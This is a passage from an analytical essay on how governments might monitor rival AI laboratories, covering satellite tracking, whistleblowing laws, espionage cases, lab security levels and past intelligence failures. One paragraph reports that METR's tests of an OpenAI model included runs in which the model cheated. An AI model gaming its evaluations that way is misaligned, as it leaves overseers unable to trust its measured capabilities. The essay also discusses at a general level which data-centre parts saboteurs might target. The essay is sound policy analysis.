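American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation into dozens of planned data centres, which found that construction in Xinjiang was going ahead as if the restricted chips would arrive. Nvidia replied that large-scale smuggling made no commercial or technical sense. Evidence that a company planned to install certain chips is useful, but weaker than a customs record or serial number showing that it received them. Customs records can miss smuggled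 chips, however, because smugglers will misdescribe the goods or send them through a third country.

Sales figures provide a rough upper limit on how many AI chips are in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that Epoch AI estimated total sales from financial reports and analysts' figures because manufacturers seldom publish exact numbers. If far more chips have been sold than anyone can locate, some large sites are probably still unidentified, but the sales total can't be used to find them.

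### Papers, job advertisements and released models

Laboratories also publish some information that satellites can't capture. In its technical report on V3, the Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with 37 billion of the model's weights active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the main run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Because DeepSeek released the weights, anyone can check the number of active weights by examining the files, but outsiders have to trust the company on the number of tokens.

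Open weights also let independent evaluators measure, without asking permission, how well a model writes software or finds security flaws. These measurements are much closer to what a worried government wants to know than a count of cooling fans. But evaluators have to wait until the laboratory releases the model or shares it with them. A poor score is weak reassurance, because other users may get more out of the same model with better tools.

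Job advertisements give an earlier sign of a laboratory's plans, for example when it suddenly recruits chip designers or specialists in automated research, though companies also advertise for projects that never happen. When a researcher stops publishing, the silence is even harder to interpret, because commercial secrecy is enough to explain it.

### Citizens as inspectors

Watching recruitment and missing publications is an old idea in nuclear disarmament. In *Societal Verification* (1993), Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that scientists keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. He thought inspectors who were right 95 per cent of the time might be good enough for other arms, but in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail everyone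 else.

Rotblat's main remedy was citizen reporting. A disarmament treaty would oblige every member to pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority. The physicist Leo Szilard had suggested in 1961 that the accused government pay the informant a million dollars, returnable if the report proved false. Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage people to invent violations.

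He had some evidence that people would do it. In a 1958 poll in six countries, at least half of the respondents in each said that they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Across the whole survey, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69 per cent of other respondents. But all six countries were democracies, and telling a pollster that one would inform on one's government is much easier than doing it.

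Rotblat argued that dictatorships too would have to sign the treaty or reveal their intentions by refusing. Those that signed would have to accept international monitoring offices where citizens could report violations. Because societal verification in his sense depends on an agreement, it is closer to consensual inspection than to espionage. A monitoring regime without treaties could still use informants, but they would lack the protection a treaty provides. Even disarmament supporters have struggled to get societal verification adopted. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton University workshop, negotiators of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" but did not agree to it.

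A community of independent analysts developed instead. In the 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published detailed handbooks on nuclear arsenals. Commercial satellite images became available in the 1990s. False American and British claims about Iraqi weapons gave outsiders another reason to check what governments said. These analysts can monitor buildings, but most have no access to the people inside them.

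### Employees who report

AI employees come closer to what Rotblat had in mind. An engineer knows whether the chips are training a model or running one for users, what method the lab is using and how the model performed last week. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to punish staff who raised concerns about risk. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it covers illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

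Lawmakers have since closed part of that gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing such risks, so someone who maintains the chips and discovers a secret training run may not qualify. Senators introduced a nationwide AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025.

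The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But the AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which are the systems a rival state would most want to know about.

China has no comparable law for AI employees. People can complain to Chinese regulators, but the Criminal Law punishes anyone who supplies state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the legal definition of espionage to include other documents and data related to national security.

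These laws mostly protect people who report to their own authorities. They would not protect a Californian engineer who told Beijing about a secret project, or a Chinese engineer who told Washington. A rival can still learn from public disclosures, though these are far more likely in California than in Hangzhou. Automation may make them rarer everywhere, because a laboratory that hands its research to AI systems needs fewer people and so has fewer potential witnesses.

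### Uneven access, false leads and target lists

The Princeton report criticises nuclear analysts for a "selective gaze", because most work in the United States or Western Europe and concentrate on countries their governments already distrust. With AI data centres, the imbalance partly runs the other way. Most sites in Epoch AI's database are American because permits, utility statements and investor calls are easiest to find there, although Epoch uses a lower size threshold abroad to compensate. A Chinese official can learn a great deal about the Abilene site from an Oracle earnings call, while an American official studying a site in Inner Mongolia has to examine smears on a fan in satellite images.

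Governments can also restrict the images. For years, US law barred American satellite companies from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those foreign competitors offered. The US government could seek similar limits on images of American data centres. Foreign companies might still sell them, but anyone tracking the sites through American suppliers alone would lose part of the record and could miss changes there.

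Companies sometimes mislead trackers without government help. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. Satellite images are good for catching this kind of exaggeration, but less useful for judging whether a leaked document is genuine. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* gives weight to a leaked transcript because it is specific, but a competent forger would also include specific details.

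Rotblat thought a government planning to cheat might flood the authorities with false reports until nobody believed the genuine ones. He proposed ignoring anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith and penalising deliberate lies. These rules would deter hoaxers, but also employees with good reason to stay anonymous.

Honest analysts also make mistakes. Epoch AI first estimated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin had 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible amount for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It published the error and corrected its method, and anyone with the images could have made the same correction. Outsiders can't check a secret agency's mistakes this way. Even so, an error of that size could cause serious trouble if a government under pressure took the first estimate as proof of a crash programme.

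Accurate findings carry a different risk, which is that they could help saboteurs choose targets. Epoch AI's annotated image of Abilene outlines the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines, the parts that Hendrycks and colleagues expect a saboteur to attack. The US and Chinese governments hardly need this image, since they have better satellites and their own analysts, but a small extremist group without those resources can download it for free.

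## What only secret collection can reveal about a laboratory

A satellite can show that a laboratory has enough chips to do something dangerous. A rival government would still want to know what new algorithms the laboratory has, how capable its unreleased models are, how much of the research AI systems already do, and what its leaders intend. To find out secretly, an intelligence service can recruit a human source, intercept communications or break into the laboratory's networks.

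### What is hidden, and what could reach it

An algorithmic advance is hard to protect because a researcher who understands it can explain it without copying a file. A human source is therefore the natural way to learn about one, though a network intrusion might also produce the code and experimental results. But a source usually knows only one team's work, and an important change may be hard to tell from many others until the laboratory tries it at scale. Barnett and Scher worry about post-training, the further training a laboratory gives a model it already has. If a small amount of post-training can produce a dangerous capability, other states may get very little warning.

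Laboratories hold test results, internal reviews and messages from staff who have tried their unreleased models. Spies could intercept the messages and hack into the laboratory's systems for the test results. If they reached the model weights, they could copy them and test the model themselves, given enough chips to run it, but they might still misjudge it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains that newer models can use extra computing power to reason before they answer, and that many tasks they fail at low effort become possible at high effort. The same stolen model could therefore look harmless or formidable depending on how much computing power the thief used to test it.

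To learn how much of the research AI systems do, an agency would want the laboratory's records of their work, which means breaking into its networks. A human source could add whether staff still design the experiments or mostly approve what a model proposes. Automation leaves fewer people to recruit and far more machine records to steal, so intrusion will probably matter more. The records will be hard to interpret, because a million logged tasks may all be routine work, with people still making the important decisions. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make significant discoveries in a data centre "with minimal observability", and list this as an open question. They think this could weaken the traditional warning signs of a rival's progress, though new signs might also emerge.

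Leaders' intentions are the hardest to collect because nobody has to write them down. A chief executive's plan to hand research over to AI systems, or a government's plan to take control of the laboratory, may come up only in conversation. An intercepted call or a source in the room might reveal it, but the speaker could be boasting or could drop the plan a week later. Sometimes there is no intention to discover because the leaders have not decided.

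### Known cases against AI companies

The public record shows that people can get at this sort of material. It seldom shows that a government sent them.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A state looking for early warning would have wanted those conversations, and if one individual could read them, a capable intelligence service presumably could too.

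Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. During the same period, a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company.

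In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had stolen the trade secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison.

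This is good evidence that an insider can take a lot of material over a long period, but it is now weak evidence of collection by the Chinese state. The court's finding of insufficient proof does not show that there was no link. Either way, the files would have been more useful to someone building a data centre than to a government trying to learn what Google's next model could do.

Prosecutors brought another Google case in February 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and sending some of the material to Iran. The secrets concerned processor security and cryptography, not AI models, and the announcement reports no verdict. Some alleged theft is purely commercial. In 2025 xAI sued an engineer who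 had accepted a job at OpenAI, claiming that he had taken confidential files.

The latest case bears most directly on a laboratory's intentions. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and on 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that OpenAI used the room for meetings on technical research, product plans, business strategy and commercial partnerships. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A government interested in the company's plans might have learned more from recordings of those meetings than from the source code.

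Nobody has shown that a government was listening. Prosecutors at first called Alfozan a danger to national security, citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. In November the prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a judge granted him bail, saying there was "no spy story" at issue. At the same hearing, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications,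 and his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

American officials also use the word espionage for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. In April 2026, the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. According to OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026), US agencies said in September that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024. Distillation may matter a great deal commercially, but it is a poor way to watch a laboratory, because distillers can question only models that customers can already use and learn nothing about the one still being tested. Just Security adds that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves the copier's model. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's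 board, warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft, and said that measures against distillation would not remove the threats from intrusions and insiders.

Espionage cases usually become public when the spy is caught, so nobody can calculate from them how often spying succeeds. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, has said he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are inside the two companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the figure without evidence, and it is best read as an insider's opinion of his former employers' security. All these cases also concern American companies, so they provide almost no evidence of how well American agencies can spy on Chinese laboratories.

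### How well the laboratories are protected

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, gave laboratories a common scale of five security levels. Each level is defined by the most capable attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
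| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged the fifth level out of reach at the time. A later RAND report extends the scale from model weights to algorithmic insights and identifies 44 ways attackers might obtain them. It says the lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing".

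The top two levels are the ones that matter if the spy works for a major power. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and insiders but did not claim to stop the most capable states. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it designs its security programme to protect against everyone from insiders to nation states, but that statement does not show that the programme succeeds. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes training in which OpenAI tells staff to wipe whiteboards, hide the company logo in public and be wary of inquisitive strangers. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. These precautions show that the companies take human spies seriously, though Coxon says they do much less vetting than defence contractors.

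On this evidence, a leading intelligence service that made an American laboratory a top priority could probably get in. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge how long that would take and how long the service would keep its access.

### The deadline

Getting in eventually is not enough. The deadline that Barnett and Scher set for a watching state covers four steps:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to disable < breakout time

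Suppose a rival's breakout time is 90 days. The watching agency takes 60 days to notice and another 30 to confirm what it has found, and the government then takes 14 to decide and disable the project. The sabotage comes after 104 days, two weeks too late. These numbers are only illustrative, but noticing and confirming take up 90 of the 104 days, so those stages offer the most time to save.

| | Detect | Confirm | Decide and disable | Total | Against 90 days |
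|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 30 | 14 | 104 | 14 days late |
| Instant decision and sabotage | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 | No margin |
| No confirmation | 60 | 0 | 14 | 74 | 16 days to spare |
| Detection in half the time | 30 | 30 | 14 | 74 | 16 days to spare |

Detection takes up 58 per cent of the total time. Even a government that had already decided to act and had saboteurs in position would miss the deadline, because the first two steps use all 90 days. It could meet the deadline by halving the detection time. It could also skip confirmation, which a frightened government can do immediately and at no cost, but it would then be attacking on a single unchecked report.

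The average can also mislead, because spies rarely have a continuous view. If a source always notices a breakout that has begun but can report safely only once every 120 days, and breakouts start at random moments, the average wait for a report is 60 days, as in the example. But the other steps need 44 days, so the report has to arrive within 46 days of the start, which happens in 46 cases out of 120, or 38 per cent. With a report every 60 days the share rises to 77 per cent, and only a gap of less than 46 days would always leave enough time. But more frequent contact gives the laboratory more chances to catch the source.

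Breakout time is uncertain. Two years into the pause that Gan models, a cheat would still need about 175 days to break out, so a response that takes 104 days would arrive in time. But in an intelligence recursion with the tenfold acceleration that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, 90 days of progress would take nine, less than the fortnight allowed for the decision and the sabotage alone. Barnett and Scher also ask whether governments would be too slow to develop their methods of sabotage in time. Preparing these methods in advance would save time, but the other side may see the preparation as the start of an attack.

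Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how long a country needs, after a political decision, to turn its computing power to a national purpose, which would help with part of the estimate. A country with more chips, spread among many private owners, could be slower in a crisis than a country with fewer chips that are better integrated with its armed forces. They also point out that a government is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. A short breakout time is therefore dangerous even when nobody is trying to break out, because each side knows it could not safely wait for proof.

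### When the stolen files do not settle it

This assumes that an agency with good enough access would understand what it found. Intelligence analysts often distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and hides, from mysteries, which nobody knows the answer to. Espionage can uncover secrets, but much of what a government wants to know about a frontier model is still a mystery to its developers.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

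A spy who stole the model and every test result would still have to choose among the same three scoring rules. The model would be well short of a 40-hour red line under one rule and far past it under the other two. More access would not help, because METR already had the results and the disagreement was over what they meant.

Research automation is even harder to measure. Laboratories devise their own measures of how much research their AI systems do, and score themselves. One laboratory might count the code a model wrote, and another the projects it led. A model could do well on the first measure while people still chose every experiment. Stolen internal figures would therefore still depend on the laboratory's own definitions.

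Secret access could still help a government detect deliberate deception. Intercepted messages might show that a laboratory's own researchers laughed at a number the company had published, or found it alarmingly low, which no satellite could reveal. But when the researchers themselves are unsure, the agency can report only that, and its government has to decide whether to attack on that basis.

An inspector would have the same doubts as a spy about a laboratory's test results, but could do more to resolve them. Two governments that had agreed to inspection could settle in advance how to score a test run that involved cheating. The inspector could also ask the laboratory to repeat the test with more computing power or explain an odd result, which a spy could not do without risking exposure.

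## How often intelligence misjudges foreign weapons programmes

A government that relies on spies to watch AI laboratories should want to know how often such intelligence is wrong. No intelligence service has published its estimates of foreign AI projects, but outsiders can check past estimates of nuclear, biological and missile programmes. Governments have declassified many of these and commissioned inquiries into some of the worst.

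### The ore and the calcium

In October 1946 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that this estimate became more precise but less accurate over the next three years. By July 1948 the analysts regarded mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, and five days later the Soviet Union tested a bomb. An American aircraft picked up debris from the test. According to Burr (2009), the office that wrote the estimates was so out of touch with this detection work that on 20 September it again gave mid-1953 as the likely date.

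Soviet security was too tight for the analysts to follow the bomb project directly, so they assessed what it would need. They expected uranium ore to be the bottleneck. Pre-war geological surveys showed hardly any high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had taken control of sources elsewhere, and Western export controls covered the processing equipment. According to the 1948 text in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the analysts had also heard that slow progress had seriously disturbed "the highest Soviet authority". But Soviet engineers were using ore that often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, and they had usable deposits in the Urals unknown to Western agencies.

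The agencies did have good evidence that the ore figures were wrong. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity, but chemists could use it to separate uranium metal from ore, and the CIA tested samples and confirmed that they were suitable. As Steury recounts, the shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors, but they decided that the known ore reserves could not support them and kept the ore figures.

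Most of these analysts were scientists, and Steury suggests that they may have trusted geological data more than a secret informant. They also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside that project and knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known in 1942. The United States had produced good intelligence on Germany's wartime nuclear programme. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that the earlier effort did better because General Leslie Groves controlled it centrally, and that the later effort lacked such control.

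### Germs and test sites

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for longer. In 1972 Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its work on them inside a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. American officials suspected a violation, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and some Western scientists believed it. The scale became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme employed tens of thousands of people but escaped proper notice because a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine, a difficulty that AI data centres also pose.

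India surprised Western agencies twice. In 1969 British intelligence told ministers to expect six months' warning of an atmospheric nuclear test, but added that India could arrange a simple demonstration at short notice. India exploded a device underground in May 1974, and nobody gave a warning. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) traces the mistake partly to an assumption that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied under safeguards. India had openly said that it considered a "peaceful" explosion compatible with its agreements. An American post-mortem found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports pointing to a test, and that each group of collectors had assumed another was responsible for finding hard evidence.

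India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised American intelligence, even though the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had just taken office, had promised in its election manifesto to give India nuclear weapons. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the CIA's inquiry, concluded that American analysts and policymakers had assumed the new government would behave as they would in its place. In 1995 the American ambassador had used satellite photographs to persuade India to abandon an earlier test. This showed India what American satellites could see, and in 1998 its engineers hid their preparations accordingly. Satellites still photographed signs of the test a few hours beforehand, but no analyst was on alert to look at the pictures.

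### Missiles that had not been built

The best-known overestimate of the Cold War concerned Soviet intercontinental missiles. In February 1960 American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 of them on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961 the agencies had the first satellite photographs and estimated that there were 10 to 25 launchers, which was probably still too high. Nikita Khrushchev had helped mislead them by boasting about mass production.

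Caution also pushed estimates up. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that intelligence professionals sometimes hedged towards the most plausible worst case, because an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. That reasoning makes some sense if a government responds to a frightening estimate by building more missiles, but much less if it responds by sabotaging the rival's project. The practice also neglected the possibility that Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to American ones, in which case an American buildup based on an overestimate could encourage Moscow to build more missiles.

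### Spies and inspectors in Iraq

Iraq is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of espionage and inspection, because spies and inspectors both judged its nuclear programme and outsiders later learned the truth.

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors eventually identified more than twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient, and Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it. In June 1991 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency photographed the magnets leaving a site on trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September inspectors seized papers describing work on the bomb. Most American analysts before the war had thought Iraq needed at least five years to build one, but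 the new evidence suggested it might have needed considerably less.

This is a clear success for inspection, but the same agency had inspected Iraq's nuclear material for years before the war and missed the secret programme, because it checked only what Iraq had declared. In 1991 its inspectors had the right to go anywhere, which Iraq had accepted after losing the war, and they used leads from intelligence agencies and a defector to decide where to go. Even with these powers, inspectors did not get Iraq to admit making biological weapons until 1995.

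In October 2002, American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear claim relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for uranium centrifuges but Energy Department specialists thought were for rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories relied mainly on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

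The commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It said this was partly because analysts had underestimated Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and so took missing evidence as a sign that he had hidden the weapons well.

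Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the war began, the nuclear team's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no plausible sign of a revived weapons programme. His staff agreed that the tubes were for rockets, and established that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged.

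The inspectors were therefore closer to the truth both times. But they could not prove that Iraq was hiding nothing, and officials already convinced that it was hiding weapons treated each empty building as further evidence. The better information that inspections provide helps only if a government is willing to change its mind.

### A photograph from inside

In 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. They showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor of a North Korean type. American analysts had noticed the building from above but had not worked out what it was. The Jewish Policy Center, which favours a tougher American line on proliferation, describes the Bush administration as "blindsided" by the Israeli evidence. Israel bombed the site that September, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building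 had very likely been a reactor.

The intelligence on the Syrian reactor was timely and correct, about as good as secret intelligence gets. American agencies could compare the photographs with satellite images and the known North Korean design. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but still only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting the plutonium.

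### What the counts find

Famous cases are a biased sample, since inquiries tend to follow disasters. A fair measure of accuracy would need a large set of estimates, but *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* notes that American agencies do not systematically check how accurate theirs were. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, gives three reasons why outsiders struggle to check: important events are rare, officials seldom put a number on their uncertainty, and the most important judgements are often secret.

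Researchers disagree about whether intelligence agencies more often overestimate or underestimate foreign weapons programmes. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American estimates of sixteen nuclear programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their work, reports that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. In *Weapons grade*, Koch puts the number of overestimates at nine and says that Montgomery blames many of them on existing policy distorting analysts' conclusions.

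Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result. He reported on Good Authority, a political science website, that American and British estimates had been right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The results probably differ largely because Montgomery and Mount gave each programme one verdict, while Bollfrass scored individual estimates. An agency that assessed a quiet programme correctly for years would therefore get many correct scores from Bollfrass but only one from Montgomery and Mount.

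The scores can also change when new evidence appears. Koch's 2010 article uses the American claim that North Korea was enriching uranium as an example of exaggeration, calling it "dubious". That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant that its staff said had 2,000 centrifuges.

The most informative count covers only whether analysts correctly judged which countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 and found close to 80 per cent correct. The study's online appendix shows a large change in accuracy that the average obscures.

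| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a country would seek weapons | 32 | 51 |
| Share correct | 44% | 84% |
| Predictions that it would not | 11 | 105 |
| Share correct | 64% | 88% |

In the early years, fewer than half of the warnings were right. Even when analysts said they were certain that a country would seek weapons, they were right in only six of fourteen cases. Nearly all the later improvement came from fewer false warnings. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. New satellites explain little of the improvement, because the estimates improved most for allies such as West Germany and Japan, which the satellites were not targeting.

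This gives some reason to hope that intelligence services could get better at judging AI. But the analysts of the 1960s practised repeatedly on countries that took years to decide whether to build weapons, and an early mistake about Sweden did not lead to an attack on it. Many of the countries were also friendly and fairly open. A service watching for an intelligence recursion in a closed rival state might have to be right the first time.

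Two of Bollfrass's other findings are less encouraging. He reports in Good Authority that agencies did worse on larger and more complex programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports. Frontier AI is large and complex, and Chinese laboratories depend partly on foreign chips. He also found that intelligence estimates tended to be better where international inspections were stricter, because inspectors make secret work harder to conceal even if they check only declared sites.

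In Bollfrass's study of India and Argentina, agencies that knew more about a country's nuclear facilities described them better, but more secret information about its intentions did not reliably make those intentions clearer. West Germany's intelligence service collected much less than its American counterpart but still understood a good deal about Argentina's capabilities, partly because a German company had built Argentina's first power reactor.

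### DeepSeek and the wrong yardstick

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best model of this kind at the time, and DeepSeek appeared to have spent far less on it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations also said they were surprised by what DeepSeek had achieved. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argued that the intelligence agencies had therefore evidently not warned them. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold quotes this argument in an August 2025 article in AI Frontiers, but says more cautiously that the release "possibly" shocked the agencies as well.

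Policymakers' surprise at DeepSeek is weak evidence that intelligence agencies missed its progress. Policymakers may have ignored a warning, and no government has released the relevant estimates. Analysts could also have followed that progress from public sources, since DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and published a detailed report on V3, the underlying model, in December. It is also unclear how surprising the achievement was. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued at the time that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs. If experts who had the technical report disagreed about whether a breakthrough had occurred, the agencies could hardly have issued a clear warning of one.

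Arnold uses DeepSeek to support his first objection to mutual assured AI malfunction, that spies would measure the wrong things. Counts of chips and data centres miss advances in algorithms, model designs and the use of data, and they can cause false alarms. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, for example, American analysts might mistake this for the start of a bid for superintelligence. The DeepSeek case closely resembles that of the Soviet bomb in 1949. Uranium ore really was scarce in the Soviet Union, as advanced chips are in China, but analysts overestimated how much the shortage would slow their rival.

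He also doubts that intelligence could keep up with sudden jumps in progress, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what was happening.

This is harder because AI development is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some at several sites, and there are others in Europe. The AI-assisted verification that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for might help, but Arnold points out that the tools may not exist until it is too late.

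Others share these doubts. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see a rival nearing the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to other warnings of miscalculation, that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are problems in any race to superintelligence. They also think there would be more time than some critics fear, since in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

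Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning their proposal would not improve any government's intelligence. But a government that prepares to sabotage its rival and announces that it will do so commits itself to acting on its estimates, so errors in those estimates matter more. The transparency measures they propose would reduce the errors, but require the rival's consent.

### What an alarm is worth

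Even a good intelligence service will raise many false alarms if the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose that in any given review there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival project is making a dangerous bid for superintelligence. The service detects 80 per cent of real bids, and wrongly raises the alarm over 10 per cent of harmless projects. In 1,000 such reviews, 50 projects are dangerous and the service detects 40 of them. The other 950 are harmless, but it raises the alarm over 95. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are true:

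0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

A government that acted on every alarm would attack a harmless project 70 per cent of the time. The service would still look accurate, having judged 895 of the 1,000 projects correctly, or almost 90 per cent. Bollfrass's figure of over 90 per cent is therefore compatible with a service whose alarms are mostly false. A service that never raised an alarm would be right 95 per cent of the time but would miss every dangerous project.

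| Chance of a real bid | Real bids detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
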